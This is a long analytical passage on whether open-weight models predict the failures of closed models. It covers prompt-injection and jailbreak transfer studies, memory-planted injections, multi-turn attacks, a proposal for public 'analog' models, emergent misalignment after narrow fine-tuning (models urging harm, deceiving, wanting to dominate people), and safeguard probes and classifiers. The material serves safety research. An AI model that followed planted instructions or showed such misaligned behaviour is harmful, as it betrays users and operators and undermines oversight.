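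Attack success rates also varied widely between models when people attacked them directly. In a one-week contest with 11 scenarios, 0.19% of attacks succeeded on Sonnet 5 and on Opus 4.8, 3.08% on GPT-5.5 and 6.66% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%. Reflection describes another contest, lasting three weeks, in which participants attack agents inside the software that runs them in real products.

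## OpenAI's open-weight model as a stand-in for GPT-5

Gray Swan's competition didn't include an open and a closed model from the same company, so it couldn't test whether an open model is a better proxy for a closed one when the same company developed both. That comparison became possible in August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before releasing GPT-5. One group of researchers has since tried the same prompt injections on both models, and another has tested GPT-5 with jailbreaks found on gpt-oss-120b. In both cases, gpt-oss-120b's failures were somewhat predictive of GPT-5's, but no more than one might expect from another company's model.

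### What the two models have in common

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes considerable overlap in training with the company's closed models. OpenAI taught gpt-oss-120b to reason with methods similar to those it used for o3, a closed model from earlier that year, and screened the training text with filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, resist jailbreaks and put the operator's instructions above the user's.

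The model card compares gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, rather than with GPT-5. Against known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers 97.9% to 99.3% of the time, depending on the type of request, which is about as often as o4-mini. But when a user tried to talk it into breaking a rule set by the operator, it kept to the rule only 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI, which built both models, writes that it needs more research to understand why.

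### The same 630 injections on six agents

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They wrote 18 ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a job candidate's profile, and paired each with 35 injections, making 630 combinations. Each injection put a button or link with persuasive text somewhere an outsider could write, such as a review or a post. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked and landed on the attacker's page. A program can check this, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

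Three of the agents ran on closed models and three on open ones. Since every agent faced the same fixed injections, one can calculate lift and sensitivity directly. GPT-5 failed on 80 of the 630, a base rate of 12.7%. The published percentages imply the following counts for the other five models as proxies for GPT-5:

| Proxy | Proxy's failures | Failures shared with GPT-5 | Transfer rate | Lift | Sensitivity |
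|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 273 | 71 | 26.0% | 2.0 | 88.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 171 | 65 | 38.0% | 3.0 | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 104 | 59 | 56.7% | 4.5 | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 192 | 63 | 32.8% | 2.6 | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (closed) | 128 | 72 | 56.2% | 4.4 | 90.0% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the lift is 38.0% / 12.7% = 3.0. A tester who had only this model would have found 65 of GPT-5's 80 failures on this set. The tester would also have had 106 false alarms, which are injections that worked on gpt-oss-120b but not on GPT-5, compared with 202 using DeepSeek-R1.

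An open model's resistance to an injection was also a fairly reliable sign that GPT-5 would resist it. GPT-5 failed on only 15 of the 459 injections that gpt-oss-120b resisted (3.3%), and on 9 of the 357 that DeepSeek-R1 resisted (2.5%). The open models in Gray Swan's competition were much worse proxies for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5 failed often enough here that there were failures to predict, and Korgul and colleagues tried all 630 injections on every model, not only those that had already worked on one of them.

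DeepSeek-R1's transfer rate of 26.0% looks poor mainly because the model failed so often. Even if all 80 of GPT-5's failures had been among its 273, the rate would have been only 29.3%. (NIST also reported security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models after CAISI tested the same version of R1 alongside GPT-5.)

### Unequal failure rates and the direction of transfer

Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1 88.8% of the time, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5 only 26.0% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better from more robust models, and that an attacker could develop them on the strongest agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

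Unequal failure rates account for this gap, as they did for part of the one in Gray Swan's competition. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 43.3% of all the injections and GPT-5 on 12.7%, and the lift is the same in both directions:

88.8% / 43.3% = 26.0% / 12.7% ≈ 2.0.

A lift of 2 is still evidence that the two models' failures are related.

Korgul and colleagues also say that the attacks that succeed against the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that succeed against weaker ones. DeepSeek-R1 fits this pattern well, since it also failed on 71 of the 80 injections that hijacked GPT-5. Llama 4 Maverick fits it less well, because it resisted or never reached 21 of them.

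### Llama's failures and its competence

Llama would be a strange choice of proxy for GPT-5, even though it has the highest lift in the table. Without an attack, it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 61% for gpt-oss-120b. An agent that fails before it reaches the injected text can't obey it, so some of Llama's apparent resistance is probably incompetence. Across all six models, 639 runs ended because the agent used up its 35 steps after encountering the injection.

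This may also explain the high lift. If Llama fails mostly on injections that are easy to find and follow, other models will tend to fail on them too. Injections that succeeded against Llama also worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 more than three-quarters of the time. A more competent version of Llama would reach more injections and might fail on many that GPT-5 resists, which would lower the lift. Testers who use a weak agent as a proxy should at least record whether it reached the injection.

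### Why the shared developer made little difference

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a better proxy for GPT-5 than gpt-oss-120b was, with a higher lift and a higher sensitivity, although it comes from a competitor. The matrix of transfer rates is detailed enough to calculate how strongly any two models' failures are correlated across the 630 injections. The correlation between gpt-oss-120b's failures and GPT-5's is 0.46, compared with 0.48 for Claude's and 0.49 for Gemini's. These differences are too small to rank the pairs, but they give no sign that gpt-oss-120b fails more like GPT-5 than like the other companies' models.

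Some of the overlap among all six models comes from the design of the injections. Buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and about 133 of gpt-oss-120b's 171. The researchers alternated buttons and links from task to task, so each probably made up half of the injections. If the two models had nothing in common except a tendency to fail on buttons, they would have shared about 33 failures, compared with 22 by chance, but they shared 65. The tendency to fail on buttons therefore explains part of the lift, and differences in how exposed each task was may explain more.

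A developer who tested only gpt-oss-120b would still have learned that buttons are more dangerous than links, which was also true of GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues confirmed the effect by trying both forms on one email task. On both gpt-oss-120b and Claude, buttons succeeded 46% of the time and links 6%.

The figures are less precise than 630 trials suggest, because the injections are variations on 35 templates in 18 tasks. The researchers ran the full set only once. When they repeated 120 of the tests, overall success rates changed by less than 3 percentage points, but individual results can differ between runs. Gemini, for example, followed an injection in one run and ignored it in another. This variation makes any two models look less alike than they are.

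The injections were also fixed, while a real attacker would refine them. On two tasks, slightly changing the injections to fit the user's request raised successes on gpt-oss-120b from 4 to 11 out of 70, but only from 1 to 2 on GPT-5. With so few successes, this only hints that an attack refined on the open model may improve less on the closed one.

### Forty jailbreaks chosen on gpt-oss-120b

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, studied jailbreaks instead of prompt injections. They ran an automated search on gpt-oss-120b and kept 40 jailbreaks whose answers had received the highest possible harm score, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Then they sent these unchanged to five closed models and counted a score of at least 4 as a success:

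| Closed model | Successes out of 40 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 90.0% | 77–96% |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 70.0% | 55–82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 70.0% | 55–82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 17.5% | 9–32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 15.0% | 7–29% |

Even with intervals that account for the small number of attacks, the gap between GPT-5 and the two Claude models is far too wide to be chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same rate, although only GPT-5 shares a developer with the proxy. The target's resistance to jailbreaks seems to matter more than its developer, as in Gray Swan's competition.

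The 70% transfer rate is for unusually strong attacks, since Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues kept only those with the top score. Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength on the proxy helps predict whether it will transfer, so ordinary failures of gpt-oss-120b would probably carry over less often. All 40 attacks also worked on the proxy, so calculating a meaningful lift or a sensitivity would require testing GPT-5 on some attacks that had failed on gpt-oss-120b.

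The closed models received the requests only with the jailbreak. On gpt-oss-120b, the final request alone drew a response scoring at least 4 for 48% of the harmful goals. If GPT-5 would also have answered some of these requests without the jailbreak, the jailbreaks account for less of the 70%. GPT-5 complied with none of the plain requests that Lian and colleagues sent it, but their requests, their judge and the filter around the model were all different, so one can't subtract their base rate from this result.

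The judge was gpt-oss-120b itself. If it overrates certain answers, choosing the highest-scoring attacks also selects for its mistakes, and the same mistakes could raise the scores on other models. Such mistakes can hardly explain the result for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0, a plain refusal, on 26 of the 40 attacks.

### Closer relatives

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also ran the search on three other open models, then tried the attacks that succeeded on each of the four models against the other three. One of the three added models was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released together with gpt-oss-120b and is about a sixth the size.

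| Attacks found on | Success on gpt-oss-120b | Success on gpt-oss-20b | Success on Qwen3 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | | 72% | 70% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24% | | 82% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 16% | | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 8% | 92% | |

The two gpt-oss models were each more vulnerable to attacks found on the other than to attacks found on other companies' models. Attacks found on gpt-oss-120b worked on gpt-oss-20b 72% of the time, compared with 16% and 8% for those found on the other companies' models. The gpt-oss-120b attacks weren't simply stronger, because they were less effective than the others on Qwen and Llama. In the opposite direction, gpt-oss-20b was by far the best source of attacks on gpt-oss-120b, although about three-quarters of its attacks still failed there.

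The two gpt-oss models had the same safety training and came out on the same day. GPT-5 is probably less closely related to either of them, which would explain why a shared developer helped within the gpt-oss pair but made no visible difference in the tests on GPT-5. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) reports that attacks on models that read pictures transferred better when open and closed models were paired mostly by developer or lineage than when they were paired at random.

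Results from even a closely related model can be misleading. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they can take effect in a later session. The attacks were tuned on GPT-5-mini, a smaller closed version of GPT-5, and then tried unchanged on GPT-5. With one way of storing memories, the success rate was 80% on GPT-5-mini and 70% on GPT-5, but with another it fell from 85% to zero. The paper suggests that the second memory system requires attacks to be formatted more precisely, and that attacks developed directly on GPT-5 would do better, so the zero is weak evidence that GPT-5 is safe with that system.

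### The proposal for "analog" models

Outsiders can compare GPT-5 with an open relative only because OpenAI chose to publish one, and that relative is aging. The release page of OpenAI for July to early November 2026 runs from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 and lists no new open-weight model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that governments should require such releases. Under their proposal, a company that deploys a leading closed model would also have to publish a small "analog" of it, on these terms:

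- The analog has between 0.5% and 5% of the closed model's parameters.
- The developer trains it on the same data, with the same objectives and a closely matching design.
- It then learns from the closed model's outputs, a process called distillation.
- The weights come out under a permissive license one to three months after the closed model.

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, present the analog as a way to get more oversight without slowing innovation. They argue that outside researchers could look for weaknesses and develop fixes on the analog, and the developer could apply what they learned to the closed model. The developer would keep its main product secret, and the analog would be too weak to compete with it.

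Their main evidence concerns fixes. They cite experiments by Oozeer and colleagues with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's representations to change its behavior. The models contained a planted flaw that a trigger could set off. The researchers learned a steering vector on a model with half a billion parameters and translated it into the representations of models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to below 5%. Lee and colleagues similarly moved steering vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion.

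This doesn't yet show that an analog would predict a closed model's failures. All these models are open and small. The translation also requires access to the internals of both models, which only the closed model's developer has. A fix could also carry over between two models that fail on quite different inputs. In the planted-flaw experiment, the researchers already knew which failure to look for. The case for the proposal is therefore stronger for developers who want to use outsiders' fixes than for outsiders who want to know how a product will fail.

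A small analog would also normally need its own pretraining run. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, sharing only the training data did little to make two models fail on the same jailbreaks. Distillation could bring the analog closer to the original, as similar training did for Angell and colleagues' proxies. But it could also create false alarms if the analog were much easier to attack than the original, as Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2 Chat was.

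#### Cost

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of what the closed model costs to train. They allow 5,700 hours of processor time for the initial training, which seems low given OpenAI's figures. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, and gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times less, so a little over 210,000. At the hourly price in the proposal, training the smaller model would cost about $2.6 million. An analog trained on all of the closed model's data would have to process trillions of words, which is expensive even for a small network. Reusing the closed model's data and software would save something, and the companies concerned could afford the higher figure, so the objection weakens the claim that the cost is negligible more than it weakens the proposal.

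#### Misuse

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 notes that anyone can strip the refusals from a downloaded model, however well those refusals withstand jailbreaks. The danger then depends on what the analog can do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. They didn't reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk in either area, and other open models came close to the biology results. This is reassuring about a model from 2025, but a small model distilled from a much more capable one might need the same test.

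An analog could also endanger the closed model. If both models fail on the same inputs, attackers could search for jailbreaks with full access to the analog's gradients and then use them on the product. Upadhyay and colleagues want developers to check before release that the analog doesn't enable this. But if none of the analog's jailbreaks worked on the closed model, researchers couldn't use the analog to find the closed model's jailbreaks either. The proposal works best if the two models share kinds of failure but few individual attacks, so that researchers learn what to look for without giving attackers inputs that work. A developer could also limit access to vetted testers, but the proposal calls for an open license. The delay of up to three months gives the company time to fix problems it already knows about, but not those that outsiders will find on the analog.

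#### Differing safety training

The proposal requires the same training data and objectives, but the analog would get its own, much smaller round of safety training, estimated at 700 hours of processor time. This separate training might not produce the same weaknesses. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models with methods similar to those it used for its closed models, yet the open and closed models differ in how well they follow the operator's rules. An analog might also be too small to benefit fully from safety training, as Meade and colleagues suspected of their 1.3-billion-parameter model.

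Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behavior may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. They recommend standard tests of how faithfully an analog represents its original. A developer could run such a test without revealing anything about the closed model's design. The developer would try a fixed set of attacks on both models and publish how many succeeded against both, only the analog, only the closed model, and neither. Outsiders could then calculate the lift and the sensitivity, and the developer could repeat the test whenever it updated the closed model.

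## Kinds of failure that open and closed models share

Gray Swan's competition gave some evidence that open and closed models share kinds of failure, even when individual attacks don't transfer. Studies that ran similar tests on both add to this evidence. They suggest that failures in open models predict the broad kinds of failure in closed models reasonably well, but are poor predictors of how often a closed model fails and unreliable predictors of which of its weaknesses is worst.

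### Attacks spread over a conversation

Researchers at Cisco, a company that sells AI security products, have run the same two types of test on open and closed models. Chang and Conley (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, sent 1,024 separate adversarial prompts to each of eight open-weight models. They also had an automated attacker hold conversations with each model, usually of five to ten turns, and adapt to its replies. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, did the same with 15 closed models and 2,006 single prompts per model. Ten of the 23 models show the range of attack success rates:

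| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (open) | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 (open) | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B (open) | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 2.7% | 24.7% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 18.1% | 73.4% | 4.1 |
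| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning (closed) | 34.2% | 88.3% | 2.6 |
| Nova 2 Lite (closed) | 34.1% | 7.9% | 0.2 |

Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded more often than single-prompt attacks on all eight open models. (Cisco describes the increase as 2 to 10 times, but its own figures give 1.7 to 8.5.) They also succeeded more often on at least ten of the 15 closed models, including all five Claude models, but far less often on Amazon's three Nova models. A prediction based only on the open-weight study would therefore have been right about the direction for most closed models and badly wrong for Amazon's.

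The open results would have been much less useful for predicting rates. Conversations succeeded 64% of the time on the average open model and 28% of the time on the average closed one, but the closed models ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than half of the open models. GPT-5.4 did about as well as Gemma 3 1B, which has only a billion parameters. A single setting can also matter as much as the difference between the open and closed averages. When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5%.

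Both studies used the same five conversational strategies, but the ranking of strategies on open models did not predict which would work best on closed ones. Role-play had the lowest average success rate on the open models, 61.7%, and the highest on the closed models, 29.9%. However, the open-model averages were all between 61.7% and 65.7%, too close for their order to be a firm basis for a forecast. In both studies, success rates varied far more between models than between strategies. Role-play succeeded 19.8% of the time on one open model and 92.4% on another, and for each strategy the gap between the most and least vulnerable closed models was 80 to 89 percentage points.

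### How well the two Cisco studies match

The two averages, 64% and 28%, come from tests that differ in several ways. Chang and Conley drew their single prompts at random from a private Cisco database, while the set for the closed models deliberately included prompts with a high success rate. In the open-weight study, GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted the conversations and judged them. The closed-model study uses success labels from Cisco's testing process and doesn't explain who or what assigned them. The open-weight study counts 499 conversations across all eight models, while the closed-model study counts 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations. Comparing single prompts with conversations on the same model is therefore safer than comparing rates between the studies.

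Even that contrast has a simple rival explanation, which is that a conversation gives the attacker more chances. Suppose each try succeeds 13.1% of the time, the average for single prompts on the open models. Seven independent tries would then succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.131)⁷ ≈ 63%,

which is almost exactly the 64% that Chang and Conley measured for conversations. The same calculation gives 75% for Gemini 3 Pro (measured: 73%) and 18% for GPT-5.4 (measured: 25%). It fails for some other models. It gives 69% for Gemma 3 1B and 95% for Nova 2 Lite, far above the measured rates, and the turns of a conversation aren't really independent tries. Still, much of the gap could come from counting, as it did when Chouldechova and colleagues compared one try with 392. Giving the single-prompt attacker seven different prompts per goal would show how much the conversation itself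 adds.

Cisco draws a stronger conclusion in its account of the two studies, calling the weakness "a structural property of the current frontier". The Nova results are hard to reconcile with that description. Cisco also has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it recommends protections outside the model and mentions its product AI Defense. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but outsiders can't rerun the open-weight study because its prompts are private.

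Cisco also reports that the gap between single prompts and conversations tended to be wider for developers that publicly emphasize capability than for those that emphasize safety. This finding depends on how the gap is measured. In percentage points, Gemini 3 Pro's gap (55) is much larger than GPT-5.4's (22), but as a ratio, GPT-5.4's is more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's.

### Twenty-four models on the same scenarios

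*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) gave 24 open and closed models the same 904 scenarios, which avoided the problem of matching two test sets. The scenarios cover 37 behaviors in six categories, and many put the model under growing pressure. In one, a user wants help polishing the finances of a company that loses $90 on every customer, and cites experience at a well-known startup program when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 (the exact failure being tested) to 5 (exemplary).

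The closed models averaged 4.05 and the open ones 3.41. These averages match the individual scores only if gpt-oss-120b counts as closed, but moving it to the open group changes them only slightly, to 4.07 and 3.44. gpt-oss-120b ranked seventh overall with a score of 3.82, well below GPT-5.2's 4.53 and a little above the 3.69 of GPT-4o, an older closed model.

Most of the difference between the open and closed models comes from two developers. Three Claude models and two GPT-5 models took the top five places. The other six closed models averaged 3.73, lower than each of the four best open models. As in the tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections, knowing who made a closed model and when helps more than knowing that it is closed.

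The models were more alike in where they failed. Robustness, which includes handling jailbreaks and conflicting instructions, was the weakest category for 14 of the 24, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.03 on robustness and 4.88 on safety, which includes refusing harmful requests. A team that found robustness to be an open model's weak point would have been right to test it first in Claude or GPT-5.2.

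But the team could have made the same choice without an open model, since guessing "robustness" for every model is right 14 times out of 24. The category may also contain harder scenarios than the others, in which case a low score reflects the difficulty of the test as much as the model's weakness.

Some proxies would have done worse than the guess. Lower-ranked models were usually weakest on non-manipulation, which includes not exploiting users' emotions and not putting commercial interests ahead of theirs. Mistral Large 3, the lowest-ranked model, scored 2.39 there and 3.84 on accepting human oversight. Anthropic's models averaged 4.73 on non-manipulation, so a tester who used Mistral Large 3 as a proxy for Claude would have started by testing one of Claude's strengths. A proxy closer to its target in overall score might have more similar strengths and weaknesses, though Petrova and Burden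 didn't test this.

Scores on single behaviors vary even more. Seventeen models scored below 3.5 on protecting private data. The open-weight Mistral Large 3 scored 1.22. Among closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.56 and GPT-4o 1.67, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored a perfect 5. Predicting that closed models would share Mistral's failure would therefore have been right for Gemini and GPT-4o but wrong for Claude.

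Petrova and Burden also found that the best single underlying score accounted for 60.2% of the variation among models on all 37 behaviors, and the next best added only 7.8%. A model that does well on one behavior tends to do well on most others, though self-preservation was an exception. An outsider could therefore test a closed model on a few behaviors and estimate its overall level from the results, without an open proxy. The statistics are somewhat fragile because there were fewer models than behaviors. About half of the variation in the underlying score is also associated with general capability.

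### Broad misbehavior after narrow training

Some failures occur without an attacker. One is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training GPT-4o on code with security holes. Its answers then included recommendations of harmful acts and statements about wanting to dominate people. OpenAI sells fine-tuning of GPT-4o, so researchers can give a closed model nearly the same training as an open one and compare the results.

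*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that after Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had chosen because the results were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Among the open models in the original study, the effect was strongest in Qwen-Coder-32B, a version of Qwen specialized for programming, which was misaligned 6% of the time according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The same training had no such effect on the ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B. A researcher would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about GPT-4o depending on which of these two closely related open models they tested.

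Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted the model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure-code version did significantly worse on 240 unrelated prompts. This comparison controls for the damage that any fine-tuning can do. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of two training runs, and three others showed it in one. Neither of OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed it, so sharing a developer with GPT-4o again didn't make them good proxies.

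Open and closed models look much more alike when trained on other data. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice, although that advice is closer in subject to the test questions about harm. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and every field produced broad misalignment. They also produced misalignment in o3-mini, a closed reasoning model, by rewarding it for bad answers. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment rates of up to 40% in open models trained on harmful advice, and some misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters.

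Researchers disagree about which open models are most susceptible. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, larger models were affected more, and only those with over 200 billion parameters were affected consistently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link to size in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. The most affected model had 14 billion parameters, and the two newest were affected least. One of those two, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because its unusual design meant the fine-tuning method could adjust less of the network. The closed models in these experiments, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are several generations old, so the results don't show whether the newest closed models are also more resistant.

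Domingues and colleagues also tested whether models with the same overall rate of misbehavior misbehave in the same ways. They measured eight behaviors separately before and after fine-tuning, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that deceives in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterward has a change of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The researchers then compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions. In 68% of the 1,317 pairs, the two models' changes in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.2. The largest difference was most often in deception. These pairs had the same misalignment rate but different weaknesses, whereas the Cisco studies found a shared weakness at very different rates, so a model's failure rate and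 its weak categories can't be inferred from each other.

### Shared failures and shared causes

If open and closed models fail in the same way for the same reason, a fix that works on one should help the other. Failures in the same category don't necessarily have the same cause, because similar training, similar tests or a common judge could also make the models look alike.

#### Training

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that behaviors may rise and fall together because developers train for all of them with similar methods. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how one part of training affects emergent misalignment by repeating their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training doesn't seem to cause or prevent the problem. But when they rewarded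 o3-mini for bad answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes a different cause, a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. This feature is a direction in the model's representations that is active in text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The paper suggests that such features may form in pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, open models trained on similar text could have a similar feature, and bad training data could activate it in both open and closed models.

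Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found evidence against one common direction. In the open model Olmo, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was similar to the one for bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but almost unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. If two datasets misalign a single open model in different ways, the fact that an open and a closed model both become misaligned doesn't show that they share a mechanism. But Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o or use OpenAI's method, so their result and OpenAI's could both be right.

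#### Test design

Li and colleagues offer a more general account, in which misbehavior spreads to questions that resemble the training data. They measured the distance between each question and the training examples in the model's representations before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, and the misalignment rate was 52.5% lower on average with the less effective format.

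An open and a closed model may therefore appear to share a failure because researchers trained both on advice and tested both with questions that invite advice. Researchers may also miss a shared failure, since training on insecure code may change a small open model in ways that the eight standard questions don't detect. Domingues and colleagues found an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions across their eight models, but the same models had become more discriminatory.

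#### Judges

Measured rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on how answers are scored. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and measured rates of 4.5% to 5.9%. The 6% rate for Qwen-Coder-32B is hardly higher, although Betley and colleagues saw no misalignment in their own control, a model trained on secure code.

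The same judge scored both open and closed models in Petrova and Burden's study, so a judge that was consistently too strict or too lenient can't explain the gap between the two groups. The judge's strictness would matter a great deal if the two scores came from different studies with different judges. On a shared sample of about 450 transcripts, GPT-5.2's scores averaged 0.63 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5's, a difference almost as large as the gap between open and closed models. The two judges largely agreed about which responses were better, and Claude showed no meaningful preference for Claude models.

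Petrova and Burden found that Claude's scores correlated closely with people's (0.84), but when asked to pick a response's specific failings from a list, Claude and people rarely picked the same ones. Automated judges may therefore be more reliable about how badly a model did than about how it failed. A judge that misreads one type of answer will also find the same apparent weakness in every model it scores.

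#### Fixes that carry over

The best way to find out whether a fix for an open model also works on a closed one is to try it on both. Knowing that the models share a kind of failure is not enough. Schreiber and Goldstein came close to running this test. They saved copies of the open models during training and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping earlier would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

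OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't let customers save such copies, so for GPT-4o they instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. The result suggests that GPT-4o and the open models become misaligned through a similar process of overtraining, but it comes from one closed model and one learning rate. The fix was also less complete on GPT-4o than on the open models.

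## A closed model with and without its deployed safeguards

When an attack on a closed product fails, outsiders can rarely tell whether the model or its safeguards stopped it. In May 2026, Anthropic separated their effects for Claude Opus 4.8 by running the same prompt injections on a browser agent with its safeguards off and on. The attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.5% with them. A test on an open-weight model could at best help predict the rate without safeguards.

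### The browser test

The model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, describes the test. Professional red-teamers, who are paid to attack systems to test them, developed injections for 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Each model got ten attempts per environment, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. Anthropic counted only injections that the agent had seen, so an agent couldn't look safe just because it was bad at the task, as Llama 4 Maverick may have in Korgul and colleagues' study.

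These are the success rates per attempt when the models reasoned before acting:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | 41% |

The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them on the other three models. The test therefore also measures how well attacks transfer between closed models, and Anthropic warns that the test may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. Someone who attacked Opus 4.8 directly, with its safeguards on, might well succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

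The last column separates the model's part from the safeguards' part:

product's failure rate = model's failure rate × share of successful attacks that the safeguards miss.

For Opus 4.8, the safeguards missed about 2% of the attacks that succeeded against the model itself (0.5% / 31.5%). An open proxy might help estimate the model's failure rate, but not the share of those attacks that the safeguards miss. That share ranged from 2% to 47% in a single test of one company's models, so there is no standard discount to apply to open-weight results. Anthropic doesn't explain the range. The safeguards may have been better adapted to some models than to others, or the few attacks that succeeded against Mythos Preview may have been the hardest to detect.

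Models that differ widely without safeguards can also perform similarly with them. Without safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments on Opus 4.8 and in 18 on Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the counts were 5 for Opus 4.8 and 8 for Mythos Preview, too close to show which system is safer.

### What the safeguards do

Safeguards can check a model's inputs or its actions. Anthropic checks inputs with probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal representations. According to Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the probes inspect material from a web page, file or tool before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier also blocks actions that it rates as potentially dangerous, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

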